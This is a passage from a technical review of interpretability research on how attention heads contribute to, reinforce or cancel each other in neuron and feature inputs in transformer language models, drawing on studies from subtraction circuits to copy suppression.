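For 325 − 329, the hundreds and tens are equal, so whether to borrow depends on the units. Because 5 is smaller than 9, there is a borrow all the way to the left, and the answer is negative. The model outputs −, then subtracts the digits in the opposite order and gets 004. Like the two-digit model, it outputs the sign first and then attends to it when computing the number. But a borrow either happens or doesn't, and the later layers treat it as a step, while neuron 17's input changes gradually with a − b.

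Quirke and colleagues tested whole heads and MLP layers. In a six-digit model, three heads deliver the borrow to the answer. Replacing all three heads' outputs with those from another problem changed the affected digit every time. Replacing any one head's output did almost nothing, so testing heads one at a time would have missed the group. Only 29 of the 46 models made fewer than 10 errors per million problems, and most of the models trained on subtraction alone did not meet that threshold.

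Larger models also seem to work digit by digit, even when a number is a single token. In *Modular Arithmetic*, Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025) identified separate groups of neurons for units, tens and hundreds in models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families. Replacing the units group's activations with those from another subtraction problem changed only the units digit, as intended, in 49% of cases for Llama 3 8B and 64% for OLMo 2 7B. These problems had positive answers and required no borrowing, so they left out the hardest parts of subtraction.

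This finding is compatible with waves, because a wave that repeats every 10 units depends only on the last digit. However, addition and subtraction may use different neurons. For each digit position, Baeumel and colleagues found that the top 100 neurons for the two operations in Llama 3 8B overlapped by only 9% to 20%.

The format of a problem seems to matter less. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) found that three Llama 3 models each use a shared set of neurons for equations, word problems and Python code. When a model solved a problem in one format but not another, copying these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one corrected more than 97% of the addition and subtraction failures.

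### Right number, wrong sign

The small model chooses the sign before the number. In larger models, a mistake in one need not cause a mistake in the other. The pretrained models that Jobanputra and colleagues tested often gave the right number but left out the minus sign, and adding five solved examples to the prompt made this error more common in Gemma-2-27B. On problems with negative answers, the examples raised its accuracy from 34% to 92% if the sign is ignored, but lowered it from 3% to 0% if the sign is counted.

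Larger instruction-tuned models rarely make such mistakes in plain subtraction. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, gave five models 48 subtraction problems each, and the models got 237 of the 240 right. The same models still make sign errors in longer calculations, such as determinants. In most of these errors, MLP layers in the last quarter of the network contribute most to the wrong sign.

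In Qwen-2.5-72B, MLP layers 75 and 78 push towards − even when the correct sign is +, and layer 77 often pushes the other way. Errors occur when layer 77's push is too weak. Signed contributions cancel here too, but they are MLP layers' contributions to a token's score rather than heads' contributions to a neuron's input.

### Which studies measured head contributions to neurons?

| Study | What the researchers measured | Separate head contributions to neurons? |
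|---|---|---|
| *2 digit subtraction* | Contributions of heads 0 and 3 to each neuron | Yes |
| Yip and colleagues | Contributions of a and b to each neuron | No, all heads combined |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | Head outputs and whole pre-activations | No |
| Feucht and colleagues | Neurons' gate and input sums | No |
| Quirke and colleagues | Effects of whole heads and MLP layers | No |
| Baeumel and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues | Neuron activations | No |
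| Jobanputra and colleagues | Answers and final-layer activations | No |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Contributions to the score of a sign | No |

The small subtraction model is therefore the only one with direct measurements of how separate heads add up or cancel in a neuron that does arithmetic. GPT-J would be a good model to measure next, because Kantamneni and Tegmark have already identified the heads that carry a and b and the neurons that use their output. Multiplying each head's output by each neuron's input weights would show whether the heads for a and b contribute separate waves, as they do in the small model.

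## How well does the sum explain neurons in pretrained language models?

In a pretrained model, a neuron's input splits as exactly on any text as it does in the subtraction model. But an exact split can explain very little, for example if it has millions of terms or changes completely from one text to the next. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the split explains some neurons well, because a single list of token scores predicts most of the variation in what six heads add to them. In deeper layers, each head's input is itself a sum over earlier components, so the number of terms grows very quickly. Researchers then keep only the largest terms, add several heads together, or study other units instead of neurons.

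### Splitting attention into position and content

In *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, Alex Gibson studied the neurons in GPT-2 Small's first MLP layer. Each head adds to a neuron's input a weighted average of the amounts that single tokens would contribute. Those amounts follow from the model's weights, but the attention weight a_i on each position i depends on the whole text.

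To get around this, Gibson splits the attention scores. A head's score for position i is linear in the normalised vector there, which in the first layer comes from the token's embedding plus a position vector. Suppose the score is the sum of a position part p_i and a content part c_i. The softmax exponentiates it, and exp(p_i + c_i) = exp(p_i) × exp(c_i), so the attention weight becomes

a_i = k_iC_i/(k_1C_1 + k_2C_2 + … + k_nC_n)

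where C_i is exp(c_i) and k_i is exp(p_i), rescaled so that the k's sum to one. The k's form the head's positional kernel, which is how the head would spread its attention if every token were the same. For example, if the kernel gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 to three positions and the content factors are 1, 2 and 1, the products are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum of 1.3 gives attention weights of about 0.15, 0.46 and 0.38.

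The split is only approximate in GPT-2, because the LayerNorm scale depends on both the token and its position. Gibson approximates this scale, which works fairly well because the token and position vectors are nearly perpendicular and the position vectors change length slowly along the text. The approximation leaves the 5% error in the attention pattern mentioned earlier.

### Why a softmax denominator can be nearly constant

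The denominator is the only part of this formula that makes one token's attention depend on the other tokens. If it were constant, each token would contribute independently.

The denominator is a weighted average of the content factors. When a head spreads its attention over many positions, the average covers many tokens and varies little from text to text. Gibson treats the earlier tokens as independent draws from one distribution. Under that assumption, the variance of the denominator is the variance of a content factor times the sum of the squared weights k. If the head spreads its attention evenly over 500 positions, this sum is 500 × (1/500)² = 1/500, so the denominator's standard deviation is about 1/22 of a single content factor's. With attention spread evenly over four positions, the fraction is 1/2. The denominator is therefore stable only if the kernel is broad and the content factors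 do not differ too much.

GPT-2 Small's first layer has heads with three types of kernel. Some focus on nearby positions, some spread their attention evenly, and others attend most to recent positions, with attention falling off slowly. Gibson uses six heads of this last type, numbered 0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10.

Words in real text are not drawn independently, so the argument needs testing. With "the" as the current token, the denominators on 1,000 web texts clustered around typical values. They varied most for heads 0, 6 and 8, which give extra attention to stop words (very common words such as "of" and "the"). The proportion of stop words differs between texts, and the denominators for heads 6 and 8 were especially unusual on computer code.

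### Six heads as one weighted count

Gibson next measures the six denominators on a single "calibration text" with a typical proportion of stop words, and treats them as constants. The current token is always "the", and its position is halfway through the longest text the model can process. Because the six heads have similar kernels, one median kernel can replace all six. Their combined contribution to a neuron is then approximately

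k_1T(x_1) + k_2T(x_2) + … + k_nT(x_n)

T(x), the neuron's score for the token x, is the sum of one term from each of the six heads. Each term is the token's content factor times the amount the token would add through that head, divided by the head's denominator and the normalisation scale.

Together, the six heads therefore act like a weighted count of the surrounding words. Each occurrence of a token adds that token's score, recent occurrences get more weight, and word order has no other effect.

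To find neurons that depend strongly on this count, Gibson took each neuron's 20th-largest token score, ignoring signs, and set a threshold that at least 100 neurons passed. The top tokens of most selected neurons suggest a clear topic. For one neuron they include "Jupiter", "galaxies" and "telescope", and for others they concern programming, religion or police work. A few neurons have only odd word fragments as their top tokens.

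### Tokens that push in opposite directions

Neuron 704 shows that a count of tokens can help separate Commonwealth from American English. Besides the spellings already mentioned, its highest-scoring tokens include "whilst", "London" and "NHS", and its lowest-scoring include "gotten", "Texas" and "baseball". Each word is only weak evidence of which kind of English a text uses, but the evidence adds up over many words. If an article about baseball in Texas uses British spelling, the scores of its spellings and its topic words partly cancel.

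The neuron was not active on the calibration text, so a researcher who only recorded activations on that text would have missed it, but the token scores reveal it.

The lists show opposition between tokens, but they can't show opposition between heads because T(x) adds the six heads together. A score of 5 could be the sum of six similar positive amounts, or of 9 from one head and −4 from another. The formula has a separate term for each head, so the heads would be easy to separate, but the paper gives only the combined lists.

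It also lists the tokens without their scores, so "Texas" may lower the neuron's input only in comparison with an average word.

### How accurate is the count?

To test the approximation, Gibson ran the model on real texts, replaced the token at the position of interest with "the", and calculated the six heads' true contribution from their outputs. On 1,000 web texts, the median correlation between the predicted and true contributions was 0.9485 across the selected neurons, and the median fraction of variance left unexplained was 0.1426.

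Correlation ignores errors that shift or rescale all the predictions, but unexplained variance includes them. With a correlation of 0.9485, the best-fitting straight line would leave 1 − 0.9485² = 10% of the variance unexplained, compared with 14% for the actual predictions. Some of the error is therefore probably systematic. (This comparison is rough, because the two medians may belong to different neurons.)

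In one of the paper's examples, the error is systematic in this way. Neuron 1710 responds to religious texts, and its predicted contribution was consistently too low on the Bible, which has an unusual proportion of stop words. If a head's true denominator is 20% below the calibrated value, its contribution is 25% larger than predicted. For one head, this changes the size of the contribution but not its sign. When heads oppose each other, the error can be larger relative to the total. For example, if one head is predicted to add 5 and another −4, the predicted total is 1, but if the second head's contribution is really 25% larger, the total is zero.

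A different calibration text can reduce such errors, and Gibson suggests using a program as the text when studying code. RoPE is harder to handle because it rotates queries and keys, so the attention score is no longer the sum of a position part and a content part. A head might score one token above another at some positions and below it at others, and a first look at Pythia models did not rule this out. T5's position scheme and ALiBi are easier to handle than GPT-2's position vectors because they only add a number to each score based on distance.

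RoPE blocks only the shortcut of predicting attention from a kernel, and the split of a recorded forward pass stays exact.

The accuracy figures also cover only six of the layer's twelve heads. The other six heads and the current token contribute to the same neurons, so a correlation of 0.95 for the count does not mean the count predicts the whole pre-activation equally well.

### Following a contribution through several heads

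From the second layer on, each head's input includes the outputs of earlier heads and MLP layers. If attention and the normalisation scales are frozen, every step from one head to the next is linear, so a head's share of the neuron's input can be split further into one term for each earlier component.

Suppose a later head attends to position j with weight a_j, and an earlier head at position j attended to position i with weight a′_i. Leaving out the scales, the embedding e_i at position i reaches the neuron through both heads as

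a_j a′_i e_i W′_V W′_O W_V W_O w

where the primes mark the earlier head's matrices. The two attention weights are positive, so the product of matrices determines the sign.

A head's share can be small even when the terms in it are large, because they can cancel. Suppose a later head attends only to position 2. Through this head, the embedding at position 2 adds 4 to the neuron's input, and information that an earlier head moved there from position 1 adds −3. The later head's share is only 1, although the gross contribution of the two routes is 7, because the earlier head opposes the token's own embedding.

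The number of routes grows exponentially with depth. In each layer, information can pass through one of the heads or stay in the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 12 heads per layer, so there are 13 choices per layer. That gives 13¹², or about 23 trillion, routes from the embeddings to a neuron in the twelfth layer. This count excludes routes through MLP layers and doesn't split each route by token position.

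MLP layers pose a different problem because their activation functions are nonlinear. Treating an MLP layer's output as a separate source keeps the sum exact but leaves that source unexplained, and it may be the most important term. Most of the methods below differ mainly in how they address this problem.

### Splitting learned features by head

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers often train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds a model's activations from a small number of active "features". Each feature has its own input weights and a ReLU, so its pre-activation splits into a sum in the same way as a neuron's.

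Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on the outputs of attention layers. Each autoencoder reads the heads' averages r_1, r_2, … laid end to end, before W_O. Cutting a feature's input weights into matching pieces u_1, u_2, … gives

pre-activation = r_1u_1 + r_2u_2 + … (plus a bias)

Unlike a neuron, the feature takes input only from the attention heads, so their contributions and the bias make up its entire input. With attention patterns held fixed, each head's contribution can be split further by token position.

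Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 features from each layer of GPT-2 Small and could interpret 80% of them on average. In a smaller model, one feature activated when earlier text suggested that "board" would come next. After "blackboard: shared black", for instance, the split by position traces this activation to the earlier "board".

They also used the features to examine all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small, looking at the ten features most closely associated with each head. They estimated that at least 90% of the heads have several unrelated roles. A pair of heads that oppose each other at one neuron on one text may therefore do something quite different elsewhere. (Their ranking could not show opposition directly, because it used the lengths of the pieces of each feature's output vector, and lengths have no sign. The split of the pre-activation does have signs.)

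They repeated the split through earlier attention layers, holding attention and the LayerNorm scales fixed. Their tool can trace a feature back to earlier attention features, but not through an MLP layer.

### Replacing the MLP layer

Transcoders make that step easier. A transcoder is a wide network trained to imitate an MLP layer while keeping few of its units active. These units, called features, read the same residual stream as the original neurons. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) calculates what a token adds to a feature through one head. Apart from normalisation, the formula is the same as for a neuron, with the feature's input weights in place of w.

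The vector the head reads at that token contains the outputs of earlier transcoder features. Each output is the feature's activation times a fixed vector, so the connection between two features separates into a part that depends on the text and a part that depends only on the weights. Dunefsky and colleagues trace the strongest connections back one step at a time and discard the rest. In a blind comparison of features from Pythia-410M, they could interpret 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

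In one test, researchers tried to work out what a feature in GPT-2 Small detects without seeing any of the texts that activate it. They traced its input to a semicolon at the current position and, through attention heads, to a surname, a year and an opening bracket at earlier positions. They correctly guessed that the feature responds to semicolons inside academic citations.

Another experiment used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 37. One head in layer 9 brings the starting year to features in MLP layer 10. These features respond to years in certain ranges and raise the scores of later years. Unlike in the subtraction model, no second head has to bring a number with the opposite sign, because the text contains only one number and the output weights compare it with every possible answer.

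Transcoders only approximate the MLP layers they replace. On this task, a few transcoder features did better than the same number of neurons, but adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply. An exact split of a transcoder feature's input gives the heads' contributions to that feature, which may differ from their contributions to any neuron in the real model.

### A feature whose largest inputs cancel

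The clearest measurement of cancellation comes from *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, for which Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a model with one layer and four heads on English text and code. The model has no normalisation or biases, so apart from the attention weights, every route from a token to a transcoder feature is a fixed product of matrices.

One feature is active at line breaks in blocks of code where similar declarations repeat, but its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text rather than from any token. Someone reading only these weights would conclude that the feature detects position.

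Position also affects the feature through the attention heads, and this contribution almost cancels the direct one. Turner and colleagues measured both in 271 texts. When the direct contribution rose by 1, the contribution through attention fell by 0.993 on average, and the fitted line explained 91.2% of the variation. The sum of the two was roughly constant and never exceeded about 30% of the amount needed to activate the feature.

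In code, the heads bring in similar amounts from tokens such as "public" whether the current token is a line break or another kind of whitespace. But other whitespace tokens have strongly negative direct weights, so they need much more input from the heads to activate the feature. The direct term thus blocks the wrong tokens even when the heads detect the right kind of code. Looking only at the heads would miss both forms of opposition, because in each case the heads oppose the current position's direct contribution, not each other.

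This example also shows that a large entry in the head-to-neuron matrix may be unimportant, because it can cancel against another route or connect a token to something that never matters when the token appears. Throughout this model, the size of a connection was a poor guide to its importance. When Turner and colleagues removed the 70% of connections with the least effect on the output, prediction loss rose by only about 0.01. Removing the smallest connections instead did far more harm.

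### What disappears when heads are added together

Anthropic's researchers have used transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how a model reaches an answer. Each arrow in a graph represents how much one feature contributes to another. If the two features are at different positions, the contribution passes through attention heads, and the arrow's value is the total across all the heads that carry it.

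Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* that the graph's arrows don't show which heads carried the information, and that freezing attention leaves out why those heads attended where they did. On many prompts this is the central part of the calculation, and a graph without it is of little use.

Separating the heads is difficult when two features are several layers apart, because of the exponential number of routes. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer and drawing arrows only between neighbouring layers. Each arrow then passes through at most one attention layer, and they can calculate each head's part of it as

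(a_s v_s V_h O_h v_t a_t) × (attention weight of head h)

Here v_s and v_t are the vectors of the source and target features, a_s and a_t are their activations, and V_h and O_h are the head's two matrices, in the row order used above. The target feature's vector takes the place of a neuron's input weights. However, arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the text in question.

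Two questions to Claude 3.5 Haiku show why the separation matters. The researchers asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and then whether it is red. The first question activated a feature for plausible properties, and the second activated a feature for statements that clash. Both features received strong input from "banana", but the source features on that word did not clearly explain the different outcomes.

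The two cases differed in which heads carried the input. A group that the researchers call concordance heads carried it for yellow, and another group, the discordance heads, carried it for red. The researchers split each head's attention score into one term for every pair of features at the two positions, which is possible because the score is a product of two vectors, one from each position. The yellow and banana pair raised the concordance heads' scores and lowered the discordance heads' scores, while the red and banana pair did the opposite.

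Opposite signs in these scores determine which heads attend to "banana", before the heads contribute anything to a later unit. The researchers then weakened a yellow feature and strengthened a red one, only where these heads compute their queries. Attention moved from one group of heads to the other, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads seem to help check sums. The concordance heads attended more to the 5 in "18+5=23?" than to the 6 in "18+6=23?".

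Splitting an attention score into parts is also limited because it explains only one score at a time. Softmax sets each attention weight based on how a word's score compares with the others, so a head may attend to a word mainly because the alternatives scored even lower.

### Dividing credit all the way back to the words

UNPACK, an attribution method from *Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026), is designed to trace the whole calculation, including attention scores and MLP layers, from a single forward pass. It first divides credit for the predicted token's score among the components that produced it. It then divides each component's credit among the earlier components that fed it, until all the credit reaches the input tokens. At a neuron, it divides the credit using the exact split of the neuron's pre-activation.

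Dividing credit in proportion to each component's contribution can produce extreme values when contributions cancel. Suppose two components contribute 10 and −9 to a neuron, for a total of 1. The first would get 1,000% of the neuron's credit and the second −900%, and later steps could magnify these numbers further. Chen and colleagues limit this growth by setting a minimum for the number they divide by, but the credit then no longer adds up exactly.

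UNPACK was tested on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Alice". Earlier research had identified 26 heads in GPT-2 Small that handle these sentences. The best version of UNPACK assigned the most credit to the correct name in 97 of 100 prompts. It also recovered three known links between groups of heads. The expected earlier heads were among the 100 strongest sources in 95% to 100% of cases, with median ranks between 1 and 3.

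The other versions did worse, even though the underlying sums are the same. Three that traced attention scores only through the keys ranked the correct name first in 1% to 21% of prompts. Two that also traced queries and values reached only 51% and 64%, mainly because they gave too much credit to the marker that opens the text. A linear sum has one exact split, but credit can't be divided as exactly across a softmax or an activation function, so the researcher has to choose a rule.

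In four larger Pythia models, with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the best version gave the correct name the most credit in every prompt.

MLP layers and early heads often score highly simply because many routes pass through them. Chen and colleagues rank components by the sum of the absolute values of their routes, which is a gross contribution, so thousands of small terms that mostly cancel can outrank one important term. Looking only at queries, keys or values brings the expected heads back to the top, but the researcher must know which of the three to look at.

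### Circuits made of neurons

Methods that use autoencoders or transcoders assume that neurons are poor units for tracing a model's calculations. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) challenge this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They trace a behaviour of Llama 3.1 8B through the model's neurons, without an approximate replacement network.

To make the model linear on a given text, the method freezes the attention weights and the normalisation scales. It also writes the activation function as x multiplied by a factor that depends on x, and freezes that factor. In a gated neuron, two sums still multiply each other, so each sum gets half the credit.

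In a gated neuron, this rule gives a head one share, while the exact split gives it two. In the earlier example, the gate sum was 1 and the input sum was 2 before normalisation, and the activation was 0.078. Each sum receives a credit of 0.039, which the rule divides among that sum's terms in proportion to their values.

| Source | Credit through the gate | Credit through the input | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
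| Head A | 0.039 | 0.019 | 0.058 |
| Head B | −0.117 | 0.019 | −0.097 |
| Token embedding | 0.117 | 0 | 0.117 |
| Sum | 0.039 | 0.039 | 0.078 |

(The last digits do not always add up because of rounding.) Head B's total is negative, which is consistent with the activation rising by about 0.08 when head B was removed. The agreement is only approximate, and the rule treats several quantities as constant even though they change when the head is removed.

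Arora and colleagues tested their method on subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "are" over "is" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect, kept the top ones, and replaced all the others with their average activations. About 200 neurons (counting a neuron separately at each position) were enough to reproduce the model's preference almost perfectly. When they instead replaced those 200 with their averages, the preference nearly disappeared. Reproducing the preference with autoencoder features took about as many features.

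Keeping about 100,000 of the strongest connections between the top 1,000 neurons, and removing the rest, preserved over 80% of the behaviour. Counting only direct connections between neurons worked better than including routes through other neurons.

In a second study, the researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The trace found 257 neurons. They picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the neurons' activations altered the model's top answer. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name another state's capital.

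These results are good evidence that neurons in a large current model can be useful units of explanation. They provide less evidence about individual heads, because the method adds up all the heads that carry a connection between neurons at different positions. Researchers could extract the separate head terms from the frozen model, but the published circuits show only neurons.

### One computation spread over several heads

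One term per head may still not be the most natural way to divide the input. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model into many simple pieces, chosen so that the model needs few of them on any one text. Most of the pieces in the attention layers covered several heads.

Many heads in the model's second attention layer attend to the previous token or other recent tokens. One piece of the query weights and one piece of the key weights together produce much of this behaviour in all of these heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing other query pieces had no comparable effect.

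The attention weights of these heads therefore do not vary independently. If one head raises a neuron's input and another lowers it, a change to the shared piece can alter both contributions in ways that largely cancel. With frozen attention, the two heads look like unrelated terms in the sum.

The heads seem to carry different information. Their value and output matrices mostly read from different parts of the residual stream, overlapping about as much as random matrices would, or less. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model uses several heads here because together they can copy more information from the previous token than one head could.

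## Why do heads write against each other, and how common is it?

Heads may write against each other to compare two tokens, erase what an earlier head wrote, reduce an overconfident prediction, or share a task that one head handles badly alone. Most of the evidence comes from heads' outputs in the residual stream or from next-token scores. Few researchers have measured neurons' inputs.

If two heads write exactly opposite vectors, they oppose each other at every neuron that reads them, whatever its weights. Opposition at one token's score is weaker evidence that they oppose each other at neurons. The score is a weighted sum of the final residual stream, much like a pre-activation but with different weights, so the same two heads may agree at many neurons.

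### Comparing two positions

The subtraction model relies on opposing heads to compare a with b, because attention weights are never negative and each head uses the same matrices at every position. Position vectors can't reverse a number's effect in the first layer, because with attention fixed they only add a constant to a neuron's input through a head.

In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Adhikari (2025) found a related division of labour in a tiny model. The task is a symbolic version of the sentences about Alice and Bob. The model sees two names, then one of them again, and must output the name that appeared only once. The task uses six names, which gives 60 possible sequences.

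A one-layer model with one head gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it got every sequence right. One head wrote roughly the sum of the two names' directions, and the other wrote roughly their difference:

(correct + incorrect) + (correct − incorrect) = 2 × correct

The heads reinforce each other on the correct name and cancel on the incorrect one. They cancel only roughly, because the contrastive head's output also has a component along the sum. The model saw all 60 sequences in training, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show that it would handle new names. Adhikari measured the heads' outputs in the residual stream, and the model has no MLP layer and so no neurons.

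### Building subtraction into attention

*Differential Transformer* (2024) changes attention itself so that a head can subtract. Each head computes two sets of attention weights and gives position j the weight

a_j − λa′_j

where λ is a learned number. Suppose one set gives three tokens weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the other gives them 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, and λ is 0.8. The final weights are 0.32, −0.06 and −0.06, so the head reads almost entirely from the first token.

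The design is meant to solve a problem with softmax, which gives every token at least a little attention. In a long text, these small amounts can add up and outweigh the attention on the relevant words. Subtracting one set of attention weights from the other removes any noise they share. In one test, the text contained six "magic numbers" for different cities, and the model had to retrieve two of them. The new design was right 85% of the time, compared with 55% for an ordinary transformer. A 6.8-billion-parameter model with the new design predicted text about as well as an ordinary one with 11 billion.

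Noise removal is probably not the whole explanation. Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025), in *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, trained their own model of this type. Its two sets of weights were similar on most tokens and differed more on the most important ones, as the noise explanation predicts. But outside the lowest layers, fewer of the final weights were close to zero than in an ordinary transformer, and many were negative. For example, in an Alice and Bob sentence, the model gave negative weight to the name that should not come next. An ordinary head would need an opposite output matrix to get the same effect.

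### Pairs of heads that subtract in ordinary models

Ordinary language models can learn a similar subtraction by pairing two heads. In *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026) connected a speech encoder to three pretrained language models. They left the language models' weights unchanged and trained only a small network that converts the encoder's output into input vectors for the language model. In each language model, they found the head that mattered most for transcription and then the head in the same layer with the most opposite output.

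In all three models, the two heads share their keys and values, which is common in current models because it saves memory. The same value vector v_j therefore passes through two output matrices, W_O and W′_O. If v_jW′_O is approximately −λv_jW_O, the pair together writes

(a_j − λa′_j)v_jW_O

for position j, which has the same form as the Differential Transformer's attention. The table gives ranges over three training runs of the small network.

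| | Llama 3.2-3B | Gemma 2-2B | Ministral 3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between the heads' outputs for the same speech vector | −0.74 to −0.72 | −0.67 to −0.66 | −0.79 to −0.78 |
| λ | 0.78–0.82 | 0.92–0.94 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Word error rate, intact | 3.3–3.6% | 3.8–4.0% | 3.0–3.4% |
| Main head can't attend to speech | 45–56% | 58–149% | 5.1–13.8% |
| Neither head can attend to speech | 3.8–7.2% | 15–39% | 3.3–4.2% |

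A cosine of −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. The error rates are the best evidence that the heads work as a pair. Blocking only the main head raises the error rate far more than blocking both, presumably because nothing then cancels the other head's output. (Error rates can exceed 100% because extra words count as errors.)

The subtraction also focuses the pair's attention on the previous word. In Llama, that word's share of the attention to speech rises from 52–57% for the main head alone to 64–67% for the pair. In Ministral, the gain is at most about three percentage points.

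Fedorchenko and Alumäe measured outputs in the residual stream and transcription errors, not neurons, but we can use the cosines to estimate roughly how often these pairs would push a neuron in opposite directions. If a neuron's input weights are chosen at random, the chance that two vectors contribute with opposite signs is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. That chance is 73% to 79% for these pairs, compared with 50% for perpendicular vectors. Real neurons' weights are not random, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

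### Erasing an earlier head's output

The residual stream has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons. GPT-2 Small, for example, has 36,864 neurons and 144 heads, but its residual stream has only 768 dimensions at each position. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggested that some components free up space by removing information that later layers no longer need.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a language model with four layers. To measure how much of a head's output b is present in another vector a, they used the ratio

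(a · b)/‖b‖²

where a · b is the dot product and ‖b‖ is the length of b. A ratio of 1 means that a contains all of b, and a negative ratio means that a points against it.

The output of L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, counting from zero) stayed in the residual stream at nearly full strength until it reached the attention heads in layer 2. Six of the eight heads there consistently wrote against it. Together they removed 90.7% of it in the median case, and between 70% and 113% in the middle half of cases.

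This alone doesn't show that the six heads respond to L0H2, because they might write much the same vectors even if L0H2 wrote nothing. To test this, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the vectors that the six heads use to compute their values, but left it in the residual stream. The heads then stopped erasing it, and the ratio after the layer 2 heads was 0.91 instead of 0.12. The six heads therefore read L0H2's output and write its negative.

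The experiment measured the residual stream and next-token scores, but it implies that neurons in layers 0 and 1 receive L0H2's output almost in full, while neurons in layer 2 receive the stream after most of that output has been removed. L0H2 still contributes its original share to the input of each layer 2 neuron, but part of the six heads' shares cancels most of it. This should hold whatever the neuron's weights are, because the heads cancel the vector itself before those weights are applied.

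Erasure can also make direct logit attribution misleading, because the method treats L0H2's original output as if it were still in the final residual stream. Janiak and colleagues compared how L0H2 and the six erasing heads contributed to the gap between the two most likely tokens across 30 texts. On average, the erasing heads removed about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution.

In one example, the model correctly predicted "bottom" after "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the". L0H2 appeared to favour "bottom" over "top" under direct logit attribution. But when Janiak and colleagues gave L0H2 input from unrelated texts, its apparent contribution stayed about the same, so it could not have come from the sentence about the cupboard. The apparent contributions of four other heads changed greatly in the same test. They recommend testing several prompts with different answers and checking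 the results by patching activations.

### Holding back a prediction

Some heads lower the score of the token they attend to. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studies one such head, L10H7 in GPT-2 Small. After "All's fair in love and", earlier components predict "love" because it has already appeared. L10H7 attends to "love" and lowers its score, which leaves more probability for "war".

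The head's weights show that this is a general pattern. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when the head attends to a token, that token's score is among the ten that fall most. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression, it kept 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions.

L10H7 improves the model's predictions on ordinary text. It also reduces the model's overconfidence, which most heads increase. In sentences of the Alice and Bob type, earlier heads copy the correct name, so L10H7 lowers the score of the right answer, and a test limited to such sentences can make L10H7 look harmful.

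The training loss gives one possible reason for such a head. Because the loss is logarithmic, raising a token's probability from 98% to 99% lowers the loss by only 0.01 if the token is right. If the token is wrong, the probability left for all the other tokens halves, which typically raises the loss by about 0.69. The increase therefore lowers the average loss only if the token is right more than about 98.6% of the time.

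McDougall and colleagues offer this as one of three speculative explanations. Another is that early heads learn to copy words too readily and later heads learn to correct for this. The third is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them, which biases the model toward repeating the current token. This can't be the full explanation, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices.

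Training records support the early-copying explanation. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, tested saved versions of Pythia models on Alice-and-Bob sentences. Early in training, the models prefer the wrong, repeated name. At step 2,000, the 160-million-parameter model chose the correct name over the repeated one only 31.7% of the time, although its general text prediction was improving.

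At that point, some heads were already copying the repeated name, but the head that later suppresses it was almost inactive, giving the name's second mention less than 1% of its attention. A thousand steps later, that share was 85%, and the model had begun to recover. Dahiya and Blondin then copied this head's final weights into the early model. In three model sizes, this closed between 35% and 68% of the gap between the early and final preference for the correct name.

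This shows that copying develops before suppression, but not that it causes suppression to develop. As Dahiya and Blondin note, the training data might produce the same order. Testing whether copying is a cause would require changing how it develops and seeing whether suppression changes too.

Both studies measured next-token scores. Most of L10H7's effect on the loss also goes directly to those scores rather than through later layers, so this head is weak evidence about what happens inside neurons.

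### Writers and cancellers

Copy suppression helps a model overall, but opposing heads can also make it worse at a particular task. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) studies heads that respond to examples in a prompt. Each prompt contains four pairs of numbers labelled A or B, and the model has to work out the rule from these examples and label a fifth pair. One rule gives the label A when the two numbers add up to more than 7.

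Wang used two families of rules, "hierarchical" (comparisons such as the one above) and "modular" (whether the sum is divisible by a certain number). Testing each family on three Pythia models gave six settings. In each one, Wang selected heads in two steps:

1. Use direct logit attribution to find 20 to 30 heads that respond to the labels in the examples or contribute strongly to the answer.
2. Change the rule behind the examples, keep the fifth pair the same, and measure how much each head's direct effect moves the answer towards or away from the label under the original rule.

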